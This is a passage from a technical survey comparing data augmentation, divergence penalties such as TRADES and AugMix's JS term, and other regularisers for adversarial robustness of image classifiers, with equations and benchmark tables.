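Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the kind of change matters. Averaging two photographs weakens edges and fine texture everywhere, while cutting and pasting leaves them intact except at the border of the pasted rectangle. They looked for support in RandAugment's individual operations. Inverting the colours did the most harm, scoring 5 to 7 points below the median operation. Posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels, lost up to 4 points. These results only partly support the explanation, because posterising destroys fine detail but inversion leaves every edge in place.

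Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of this work, offered diversity as another explanation. They produced 10,000 images with each method and looked for the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same method. A good method should produce images that are as close to the test set as to the training set. The shares in per cent were:

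| Source of images | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 95.9 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Cutout | 94.2 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| CutMix | 84.0 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Diffusion model | 21.8 | 20.2 | 58.1 |

CutMix images are more varied than Cutout or mixup images, which fits CutMix's larger gain. But Cutout made networks more robust than mixup did, even though its images are hardly more varied. Diversity and intact detail may both matter, and neither experiment separates their effects.

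### Where the studies disagree

Although their conclusions seem to differ, Rice and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues both found that mixup reduces the late decline in robust accuracy, and neither found a clear benefit without weight averaging. But their choices of mixing parameter differ widely. Rice and colleagues preferred $\alpha = 1.4$, which moves an image 37% of the way to another on average, compared with 14% at $\alpha = 0.2$. They wanted the best network at the end of a full training run, where stronger blending helps most because it prevents more of the decline. Early stopping and weight averaging make the decline less important relative to the damage from heavy blending.

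The results for RandAugment conflict more directly. It lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points for Gowal and colleagues but raised it by about one point, to 55.5%, for Rebuffi and colleagues, who used averaging and searched for suitable strengths. Leaving out the most harmful operations raised the result to 56.5%, and adding CutMix raised it to 58.1%. This suggests that much of the 3.4-point drop came from settings designed for ordinary training, although the two studies also differ in their loss function and length of training.

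*Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) reports significant gains in both standard and robust accuracy from augmentation without any other remedy. Li and Spratling find that the results depend on how hard the augmented images are for the network and how varied they are. The network can still memorise the training images if the augmentation is too easy, and it underfits if the augmentation is too hard. If they are right, the earlier attempts failed because mixup, Cutout and the default versions of other methods have the wrong balance of difficulty and variety, not because augmentation needs averaging to work. Their result supports well-designed augmentation in general but doesn't show that blending is the best form of it.

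The amount of data could also explain some of the disagreement, because a network trained on only a few images of a class has more to gain from extra variety. *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) studies datasets in which a few classes have many images and most have few. On these datasets, augmentation alone reduced robust overfitting and significantly improved robustness, which the paper attributes to more diverse training data. It contrasts this with weaker results on balanced datasets.

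### Does CutMix still help with generated images?

If augmentation makes up for a lack of data, its benefit should shrink as the training set grows. The earlier version of the work by Rebuffi and colleagues tested this in two ways. One added 500,000 real images from another collection. The other added a million images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into pictures step by step. The generator had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so it introduced no new photographs. All networks in the next table used weight averaging, and the figures are robust accuracies in per cent at 8/255:

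| Training images | Network | Without CutMix | With CutMix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 36 million parameters | 54.4 | 57.5 | +3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 only | 267 million parameters | 57.2 | 60.1 | +2.9 |
| With generated images | 36 million parameters | 60.7 | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| With generated images | 267 million parameters | 63.6 | 64.2 | +0.6 |
| With extra real images | 36 million parameters | 63.1 | 62.1 | −1.0 |
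| With extra real images | 267 million parameters | 65.9 | 66.6 | +0.7 |

Generated images alone raised robust accuracy about twice as much as CutMix alone. Adding CutMix to generated images gave the smaller network no further gain and the larger one 0.6 points, only slightly more than the variation between training runs. With extra real images, CutMix made the smaller network less robust. Rebuffi and colleagues think this network lacked the capacity to learn from both so many real images and the CutMix images.

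The benefit shrinks partly because the network sees each image fewer times. Without added data, it sees each CIFAR-10 image 400 times. The runs with generated images were twice as long, but 70% of the images were generated, so the network saw each original about 240 times and each generated image only about 28 times. That gives it less opportunity to memorise perturbations of particular images. With the diffusion model's images, robust accuracy stayed stable late in training even without CutMix or averaging, so CutMix had little decline to prevent.

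The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. A million images from two older kinds of generator raised robust accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the diffusion model, and didn't prevent robust overfitting. In the comparison of nearest images, the diffusion model's images were also much closer to the test set than CutMix images were. With better generators, CutMix would probably add even less at this budget.

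With generated images, CutMix still raised standard accuracy by 1.4 points on the smaller network and 1.6 on the larger one. It also improved robustness to attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. At a limit of 128/255, the gains were 1.3 and 2.1 points, respectively.

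## What do divergence terms add to blending?

A divergence term in the training loss penalises a network for giving different predictions on related inputs. Several defences combine such a term with blending, and the term makes networks more accurate on blurred or noisy images. It helps much against attacks only if one of the related inputs is an adversarial example, and most of the robustness then comes from that example.

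### Two ways to measure disagreement

The KL divergence between two predictions $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

where the sum runs over the classes. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence first averages the predictions and then measures how far each is from the average:

$$M = \tfrac12(p+q), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,M).$$

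Suppose a network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for a photograph and (0.6, 0.4) for an altered copy. The KL divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$. For the JS divergence, the average prediction is (0.75, 0.25). The KL divergences of the two predictions from this average are 0.072 and 0.054, and the JS divergence is their mean, about 0.063.

Swapping the two predictions changes the KL divergence to 0.311 but leaves the JS divergence the same. This symmetry is convenient when neither prediction is an obvious reference. Unlike the KL divergence, the JS divergence also has an upper limit, which is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for two predictions and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for three.

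The limit has a large effect on training. In the next table, the first prediction is always (0.99, 0.01). The "pull" is the size of the gradient that raises the first class's score in the second prediction, with the first prediction held fixed.

| Second prediction | KL | JS | Pull of KL | Pull of JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
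| (0.01, 0.99) | 4.50 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| (0.0001, 0.9999) | 9.06 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.0005 |

The JS divergence produces very little gradient for a prediction that confidently contradicts the first one. This is useful if an alteration has ruined the image, because one bad copy can't dominate a training step. But it's a drawback if the second input is an adversarial example that has completely fooled the network, since this is the case that most needs correcting.

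KL has a different weakness when there are many classes. *THAT* (2021) argues that those with small probabilities dominate the sum. Suppose the right class has a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 other classes share the rest equally. If half of those small probabilities fall by 50% and the others rise by 50%, the KL divergence is 0.07, even though the right class's probability hasn't changed.

The methods below differ mainly in which predictions they compare:

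| Method | Predictions compared | Intended effect on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation consistency | The prediction on a blend, and the blend of two predictions | Moves it into gaps between groups of images |
| AugMix | An image and blends of its own altered copies | Keeps it from separating an image from those copies |
| TRADES | An image and its adversarial example | Moves it beyond the attacker's budget |

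### Interpolation consistency

Verma, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolation Consistency Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, extended mixup to images without labels. Their method blends two unlabelled images $u_j$ and $u_k$ and trains the network to predict the same blend of its own predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + w(t)\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_\theta(\lambda u_j + (1-\lambda)u_k) - \big(\lambda f_{\theta'}(u_j) + (1-\lambda) f_{\theta'}(u_k)\big)\big\|^2.$$

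The targets come from a copy of the network whose parameters, $\theta'$, are a running average of the network's own. If the averaged network predicts (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) for the two images and $\lambda = 0.7$, the target for the blend is (0.69, 0.31). The experiments measured disagreement by squared error instead of KL or JS. The weight $w(t)$ increases during the first quarter of training.

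The method assumes that images of one class form clusters, so a good boundary runs through regions with few images. With ten equally common classes, two random images belong to different classes nine times out of ten, so their blend often falls in one of these sparse regions between clusters. Verma and colleagues point out that random noise rarely moves an image towards such a region, and that searching for an adversarial direction takes more computation.

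The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with only a few thousand labels. The table gives percentage error rates on unaltered images. Mean Teacher, an earlier method, also takes its targets from an averaged network but doesn't blend inputs.

| Training | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 39.95 | 21.75 |
| Labelled images with mixup | 36.48 | 19.67 |
| Mean Teacher | 21.55 | 12.31 |
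| Interpolation consistency | 15.48 | 7.29 |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that blending helps a lot here, although the method also used mixup on the labelled images. On SVHN with 250 labels, the method did slightly worse than Mean Teacher (4.78% error against 4.35%).

These results concern accuracy with few labels, not robustness to attacks. There is little reason to expect the divergence term to provide more robustness than mixup, because it constrains the network on the same straight lines between pairs of images. Once the averaged network confidently predicts the right class for both images, the target for their blend is nearly the same as the ordinary mixup label.

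### AugMix

AugMix blends altered copies of a single image, so the label stays the same. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*, define mix-based methods as those that combine several training samples, and place AugMix among the hybrids that also alter single samples. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, describe the procedure:

1. Make three copies of the image and apply one to three random operations to each, such as rotation or posterising.
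2. Average the copies with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original image, using a mixing weight from $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered image.

With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two results, the loss is

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x), f(x_1), f(x_2)\big),$$

where the JS divergence is now the average KL divergence of three predictions from their mean. Only the original image contributes to the cross-entropy. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) gives AugMix's weight as $\beta = 12$ and explains that the term trains the network to ignore the alterations. At that weight, even the modest disagreement of 0.063 in the earlier example would cost 0.76, while the cross-entropy of a 90% confident correct prediction is only 0.11.

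Hendrycks and colleagues designed the method for common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. They left out operations that overlap with the corruptions in the test, so a network couldn't simply memorise them. They also added the components one at a time, with these error rates in per cent for a wide network on corrupted images:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
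| One altered copy, no blending | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One altered copy, with the JS term | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended copies, without the JS term | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Blended copies, with the JS term (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

The random alterations alone provide most of the improvement. Adding the JS term to blending reduces error by another 1.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.9 on CIFAR-100-C. Blending contributes more than the JS term on both datasets, regardless of which is added first. Blending *different* images seems to have a different effect, because applying AugMix on top of mixup raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest label conflicts as a possible cause.

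None of these tests involved an attacker. An agreement penalty on rotated and posterised copies keeps the boundary away from those copies, but it does not protect against the small, specific change an attacker looks for. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, state that AugMix on its own is not robust to adversarial examples.

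### TRADES

TRADES, the variant of adversarial training with a KL penalty, compares an image with the nearby input on which the network's prediction differs most. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, extended the idea from two classes to many with the loss

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

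The method perturbs images instead of blending them. It uses PGD to search for a perturbation that increases the KL divergence between the predictions for the original and perturbed images, rather than the cross-entropy. The search has to start from a slightly perturbed copy because the two predictions are identical at the original image and the gradient there is zero.

The loss follows from splitting robust error into ordinary error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. The cross-entropy term reduces ordinary error, while the KL term reduces boundary error by pushing the boundary away from the images.

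Zhang, Xing and colleagues give a toy example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class alternates from each interval of width $\varepsilon$ to the next. A classifier that follows the pattern makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can always fool it. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A large $\beta$ favours the constant classifier, and a small $\beta$ favours the accurate one.

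The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10. These are accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The last column, the difference between the other two, estimates the boundary error.

| Weight $\beta$ | Standard | Robust | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 64.8 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 42.3 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 31.1 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 5.9 points. The balance between the two losses also changes during training. According to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), the clean cross-entropy dominates TRADES in the first epochs. TRADES is still a common baseline, and *SORA* (2026) uses it with a weight of 6.

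### An adversarial example inside AugMix

RobustAugMix replaces one of AugMix's two altered images with an adversarial example $x+\delta$. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested it on medical images, together with a modification called RTDA (robust training with data augmentation). With $A(x)$ for the remaining altered image, the losses are

$$\text{RobustAugMix:}\quad \ell(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x), f(A(x)), f(x+\delta)\big),$$

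$$\text{RTDA:}\quad \ell(f(x+\delta), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x), f(A(x)), f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The JS term is the same in both, but RTDA also trains the network to give the adversarial example its correct label. Seven-step PGD produced the adversarial examples for training, and 20-step PGD attacked the finished networks. The perturbation limits differed by dataset and don't correspond to the usual 8/255.

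The drawback of RobustAugMix was clearest on lung ultrasound images, which the networks classified as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. At the largest perturbation tested, RobustAugMix's accuracy dropped to around 30%, while RTDA's stayed above 70%. Plain adversarial training was at least as robust as RTDA throughout, and RTDA lost some accuracy on unaltered images. On chest X-rays, RTDA again withstood strong attacks better than RobustAugMix, but plain adversarial training beat it by 3 to 5 points at the larger perturbation limits.

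The gap between the two methods fits the table of pulls above. When an adversarial example completely fools the network, the JS term barely corrects the mistake, but the cross-entropy in RTDA still pulls at nearly full strength. TRADES avoids this problem because its KL term also keeps its pull.

On mammograms, by contrast, RTDA was the most robust method up to a perturbation limit of 8. The attack may have been weak, though, because even the undefended network stayed above 50% accuracy until the limit reached 5, more than 30 times the limit used in training. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that the high resolution of the images makes attacks harder to craft. That seems doubtful, because more pixels usually give an attacker more values to change. A test with AutoAttack would have helped show whether the attack was weak.

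These experiments also provide little evidence about blending. The altered training images seem to have been copies with contrast changed to match the shifts in the test, and it's unclear how much AugMix-style blending remained. RTDA performed well under those shifts on X-rays and mammograms, but AugMix and RobustAugMix did better on ultrasound.

### Terms added to other augmentations

Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, combined AugMix with Noisy Feature Mixup, which blends hidden features and adds noise. The method blends two images, blends AugMix versions of the same two images with the same mixing weight, and penalises disagreement between the two predictions:

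$$L = L_{\text{NFM}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{JS}\big(f(\mathrm{Mix}_\lambda(x,x')),\; f(\mathrm{Mix}_\lambda(A(x),A(x')))\big)\Big].$$

Here $L_{\text{NFM}}$ is the loss of Noisy Feature Mixup, and $\mathrm{Mix}_\lambda$ includes its noise. In a toy problem with two classes, this produced the smoothest decision boundary of the methods compared. Accuracy was more than 4 points higher than with AugMix on corrupted ImageNet images and on a set of drawings, graffiti and other renditions.

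AugMix also has a JS term, so that improvement must come largely from the other changes, such as the noise and the blending of different images. The improvement is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that adding mixup to AugMix did harm. The difference may be due to the noise, or to NoisyMix comparing two blends of the same pair.

Erichson and colleagues also proved that, for small blends and little noise, the training loss is approximately an upper bound on the sum of the loss under a small attack, the JS term and a smoothness term. The proof needs the same kind of assumptions as the mixup theorem, and the protected distance again depends on the data. They present the method as a defence against corruptions.

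Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, wanted to make strong augmentations work in adversarial training. They first confirmed that AutoAugment alone reduces robustness. It lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under GAMA, a strong gradient attack, from 50.0% to 48.1% for a ResNet-18 and from 55.6% to 54.0% for a wide network, while standard accuracy barely changed. They attribute this to the altered images differing too much from the test images at the pixel level, where the attacker operates.

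DAJAT trains on three versions of each image, one that is only cropped and flipped and two produced by AutoAugment. It applies the TRADES loss to each version and adds a JS term across the predictions for the three unattacked versions. The simple version is meant to guide the network's learning from the harder ones. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) instead applies the JS divergence to predictions for adversarial examples of two altered versions.

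DAJAT improved robust accuracy and gave large gains in standard accuracy, but these improvements can't all be attributed to the JS term, because the method also keeps separate normalisation layers for simple and complex versions, averages the weights, and trains against perturbations of the network's parameters. The JS term has a weight of 1, compared with 12 in AugMix, and it never compares an image with its adversarial example. DAJAT doesn't blend images, so its results are evidence about varied training data and agreement penalties rather than blending.

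### RegMix regularises outputs only

Despite its name, RegMix doesn't blend inputs. Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, combine two penalties on a network's outputs in a fast form of adversarial training. Let $p_{\text{start}}$ be the prediction at the perturbation where the attack begins, $p_{\text{adv}}$ the prediction on the finished adversarial example and $p_{\text{clean}}$ the prediction on the unaltered image. For CIFAR-10, the full penalty is

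$$50\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{start}}) + 20\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{start}}\,\|\,p_{\text{adv}}) + 20\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{clean}}).$$

The baseline, FGSM-PGK, already penalises the squared distance between the first two predictions. The comparison therefore shows what happens when one measure of disagreement replaces another. The accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

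| Penalty | Standard | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (FGSM-PGK) | 81.58 | 56.08 | 49.51 |
| First two KL terms | 81.43 | 56.88 | 49.73 |
| All three KL terms | 80.08 | 57.46 | 49.86 |

The gain is 1.4 points under PGD but only 0.35 under AutoAttack, and standard accuracy falls by 1.5 points. A gain of 0.35 points could largely be chance variation between training runs.

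Liu and Ojha also claim better defence against stronger perturbations. On a wide network at 16/255, robust accuracy rose from 48.2% to 49.4% under PGD but fell from 34.8% to 34.6% under AutoAttack. The KL terms seemed to stabilise training. At 8/255, the baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.4% at its best checkpoint to 40.3% at its last, while RegMix stayed at 53.0%.

### Which part provides the robustness?

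An experiment by Zhang, Xing and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the adversarial example. They trained a network with an older method that, like TRADES, penalises disagreement between the predictions for an image and a perturbed copy, but perturbs the copy with random Gaussian noise instead of an attack. Under 20-step PGD, the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.15%, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. The two methods differ in other details, but a gap of 56 points is hard to explain without the use of adversarial examples in training.

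The divergence term itself adds far less, since plain adversarial training with early stopping can match the published robust accuracy of TRADES. The term is still useful because its weight lets a developer balance standard and robust accuracy.

Blending also adds little. Even CutMix with weight averaging gained only about three points under strong attacks. Adversarial examples are clearly the essential part of a defence, although these comparisons come from different experiments.

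Against common corruptions, however, AugMix works better than adversarial training. On the same CIFAR-10-C test, AugMix reduced the error from 26.9% to 11.2%, while adversarial training reduced it only to 26.2%. Erichson and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training protecting mainly against fine-grained, high-frequency changes, whereas many corruptions alter the broad, low-frequency structure of an image.

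## How does blending compare with other regularisers?

Blending raises standard accuracy more than weight decay, label smoothing or random noise do, and all four add similarly little computation. None of them gives much protection against an iterative attack. Regularisers protect better when they limit the loss around an image, either in every direction or in the direction an attack would take. These regularisers need extra passes through the network, though some need far fewer than adversarial training.

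### Orientation and smoothing

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, argue that adversarial training does two jobs at once. They approximate the loss near an image by a straight line:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x).$$

An attacker who may change each value by $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by following the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does. This raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For a small budget, adversarial training therefore approximately minimises

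$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1\big].$$

The first term orients the decision boundary so that images of different classes fall on different sides. The second term smooths the network by making the loss less steep. A useful classifier needs both. When Helland and VanHoudnos gave the KL penalty in TRADES a weight of 10,000, the network classified every image as a ship, so no attack could change its answer, but it was useless as a classifier.

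Mixup does the same two jobs, since its loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus penalties on slope and curvature. It penalises slopes towards other training images, so it can fail to penalise a steep direction in which the images hardly vary, as in the earlier two-feature example. An input-gradient penalty covers slopes in all directions, but only at the image itself. Adversarial training searches for the worst direction and recalculates it as the image moves, so it also penalises slopes that become steep a short distance away.

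The way a penalty adds up the slopes also matters. Two gradients on a CIFAR-10 image can both have Euclidean length 1, with one concentrated on a single value and the other spread evenly over all 3,072. A penalty on Euclidean length is the same for both. But an attacker who can change each value by up to $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by only $\varepsilon$ in the first case and by $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon \approx 55\varepsilon$ in the second. The sum of absolute entries reflects this difference, yet several published gradient penalties use the Euclidean length.

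### Weight decay, noise and label smoothing

Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, where $\kappa$ sets the strength. It penalises large parameters regardless of the input, so it favours no particular direction around an image. Helland and VanHoudnos used weight decay for all their networks, but the undefended network's accuracy still fell quickly to zero under PGD.

Gaussian noise does act on the input. If $\xi$ is random noise of unit variance, the average loss on noisy copies of an image is approximately

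$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\ell(x+\sigma\xi)\big] \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_j^2}.$$

The slope of the loss cancels out on average, because noise is as likely to move an image down the slope as up it. The remaining effect depends on the total curvature over all pixel values, so one exploitable direction among thousands has little influence.

Label smoothing leaves the image alone and moves a share $s$ of the label from the right class to the other $K-1$ classes. Write $z_k$ for the network's raw score for class $k$ and $y$ for the right class. The smoothed loss is then exactly

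$$\ell_{\text{smooth}} = \ell + s\Big(z_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y} z_k\Big),$$

so label smoothing is ordinary training plus a penalty on the right class's lead over the average of its rivals. With pure labels, the loss keeps falling as that lead grows. With ten classes and $s = 0.1$, it is lowest at a lead of $\ln 81 \approx 4.4$. Logit squeezing has a similar aim but penalises the size of the scores directly, for instance by adding $\kappa\|z\|_2^2$.

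Zhang and colleagues compared mixup with these methods on one CIFAR-10 network, using two strengths of weight decay. The table gives the percentage of unaltered images misclassified. Where they tried several strengths of noise or smoothing, it shows the best result.

| Change to training | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.53 | 5.04 |
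| Label smoothing | 5.25 | 5.02 |
| Blended images, label of the nearer one | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Blended images with label smoothing | 4.98 | 5.06 |
| Mixup between similar images | 4.98 | 5.26 |
| Mixup | 4.24 | 4.68 |

Mixup was clearly the best. With weak weight decay, it beat the combination of blended images and label smoothing by about 0.7 points, so matching each label to its own blend helps more than softening all labels equally. Restricting mixup to similar images, by choosing each image's partner from its 200 nearest neighbours, lost more than half of the gain.

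Stronger weight decay helped ordinary training but made mixup worse, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that mixup already regularises the network. The smaller differences are weaker evidence, because 0.1 points is only ten test images. Too much noise was seriously harmful, pushing the error above 7% at the highest level tested. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack any of these networks, so the comparison shows which method generalises best to ordinary images but doesn't measure robustness.

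### Can softer labels replace adversarial training?

Shafahi and colleagues asked in the title of a 2018 article whether label smoothing and logit squeezing could replace adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) reported that label smoothing was competitive with adversarial training and needed no extra computation. They also proposed variants, including one that gives the whole share $s$ to the class with the lowest score.

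They illustrate a possible mechanism with a linear classifier. Feature $j$ has the average value $\mu_j$ in one class and $-\mu_j$ in the other, with standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The most robust weights are proportional to

$$w_j \propto \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(|\mu_j|-\varepsilon,\,0)}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

A robust classifier ignores any feature that an attacker can cancel out completely. Suppose there are ten features with standard deviations of 1, 0.9 and so on down to 0.1, each with a mean equal to its variance. The most accurate classifier for unaltered inputs weights all ten equally, but the most robust classifier at an attack budget of 0.1 drops the last three. In this toy problem, the variant of label smoothing gave larger weights to the more useful features. It was more accurate under attack than the equal-weight classifier and lost little accuracy on unaltered inputs.

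It's harder to see why this should carry over to deep networks, because a network can satisfy softer labels simply by shrinking all its scores. If the loss surface is roughly straight, an attack on class $y$ in favour of class $k$ succeeds when

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1 \;\ge\; z_y - z_k.$$

Shrinking all the scores reduces the slope and the lead by the same factor, so the attack still succeeds. Label smoothing helps only if it reduces the slope by a larger factor than the lead. Goibert and Dohmatob use 1 in place of the lead in their condition for a successful attack, so they count any reduction in slope as a gain in robustness.

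Goibert and Dohmatob's experiments don't settle the matter either. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet with standard label smoothing, accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) was 25.4% with $s = 0.005$ and 38.9% with $s = 0.4$. FGSM is a one-step attack, and one-step results can be as misleading for label smoothing as for mixup. Goibert and Dohmatob also used iterative attacks, but they limited the Carlini–Wagner attack's iterations on this network and conceded in a footnote that more iterations "would have broken the models".

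The adversarial training in the comparison was also weak, because it used only three PGD steps. The ResNet experiments left it out because it took too long. On LeNet, a much smaller network, no defence, including adversarial training, exceeded 16.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at the same budget.

Defensive distillation, a closely related method, has been tested more rigorously. It trains one network on the softened predictions of another, and it looked effective until Carlini and Wagner's attack broke it. Helland and VanHoudnos retested it with 50 PGD steps and up to ten random restarts, and its accuracy fell to zero at small perturbations, as did the undefended network's. Softer labels may still be useful within adversarial training, where Lee and colleagues gained a few points under PGD, but there is no good evidence that they can replace it.

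### Penalties on slopes

An input-gradient penalty adds the size of the loss gradient to the training loss:

$$\ell(x) + \kappa\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_q,$$

with $q = 1$ for the sum of absolute entries and $q = 2$ for the Euclidean length. A Jacobian penalty looks at all of the network's outputs and not only at the loss for the right class. Its loss is

$$\ell(x) + \kappa\,\|J(x)\|_F^2,$$

where the matrix $J(x)$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel value, and $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

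Training with either penalty requires computing how a gradient changes as the parameters change, which means backpropagating through a backpropagation. Zhang and colleagues presented mixup as an alternative that reduces gradients towards other training images without this extra computation.

Helland and VanHoudnos compared two penalties with undefended training, adversarial training and TRADES, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The first was a gradient penalty with $q = 1$. The second, derived from TRADES by a second-order expansion, was a form of Jacobian penalty that weights each output by its effect on the predicted probabilities. Under the same 50-step attack, models trained with either penalty were more robust than the undefended model but less robust than those trained with adversarial training or TRADES. The two penalties also gave the lowest standard accuracy in the comparison.

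These penalties therefore do more than mislead FGSM, but they aren't a full substitute for adversarial training. The comparison may be a little unfair to them, because the networks trained for only 15 epochs and such penalties need tuning. The gradient penalty had 64 times the weight given by the straight-line approximation, which suggests that the approximation alone is a poor guide to the right weight.

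### Why slopes at the image are not enough

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, give a reason why a gradient penalty falls short. Suppose that the loss must rise by $c$ before the classifier makes a mistake. Let $g$ be the gradient at the image and $\nu$ the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the distance to the nearest adversarial example in a second-order approximation is

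$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $\|g\|_2 = 1$ and $c = 1$, this gives:

| Curvature $\nu$ | Distance to the adversarial example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.20 |

A gradient penalty can't tell these four cases apart, because the slope at the image is the same in all of them.

The assumption about direction is roughly right in practice. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. This fine-tuning also greatly reduced the curvature. The networks' accuracies at 4/255, in per cent, show what that meant for an attacker:

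| Network | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

When the loss is nearly linear around an input, a one-step attack finds almost all the adversarial examples that a twenty-step attack finds. Against mixup networks, twenty-step attacks find many more than one-step attacks, so the loss of these networks probably remains strongly curved in the directions that attackers use.

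Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that a straighter loss helps robustness. But the slope also has to be gentle, as it does with mixup's linear behaviour.

### Curvature regularisation

To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without training them on adversarial labels or losses. Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance $h$ away:

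$$\ell(x) + \kappa\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz) - \nabla\ell(x)\big\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|_2}.$$

If the loss is linear between the two points, its gradients there are equal and the penalty is zero. The direction $z$ is the FGSM direction, because curvature tends to be high along it. The finite distance between the points matters because a ReLU network's scores have zero curvature at almost every point, even if the slope changes sharply nearby.

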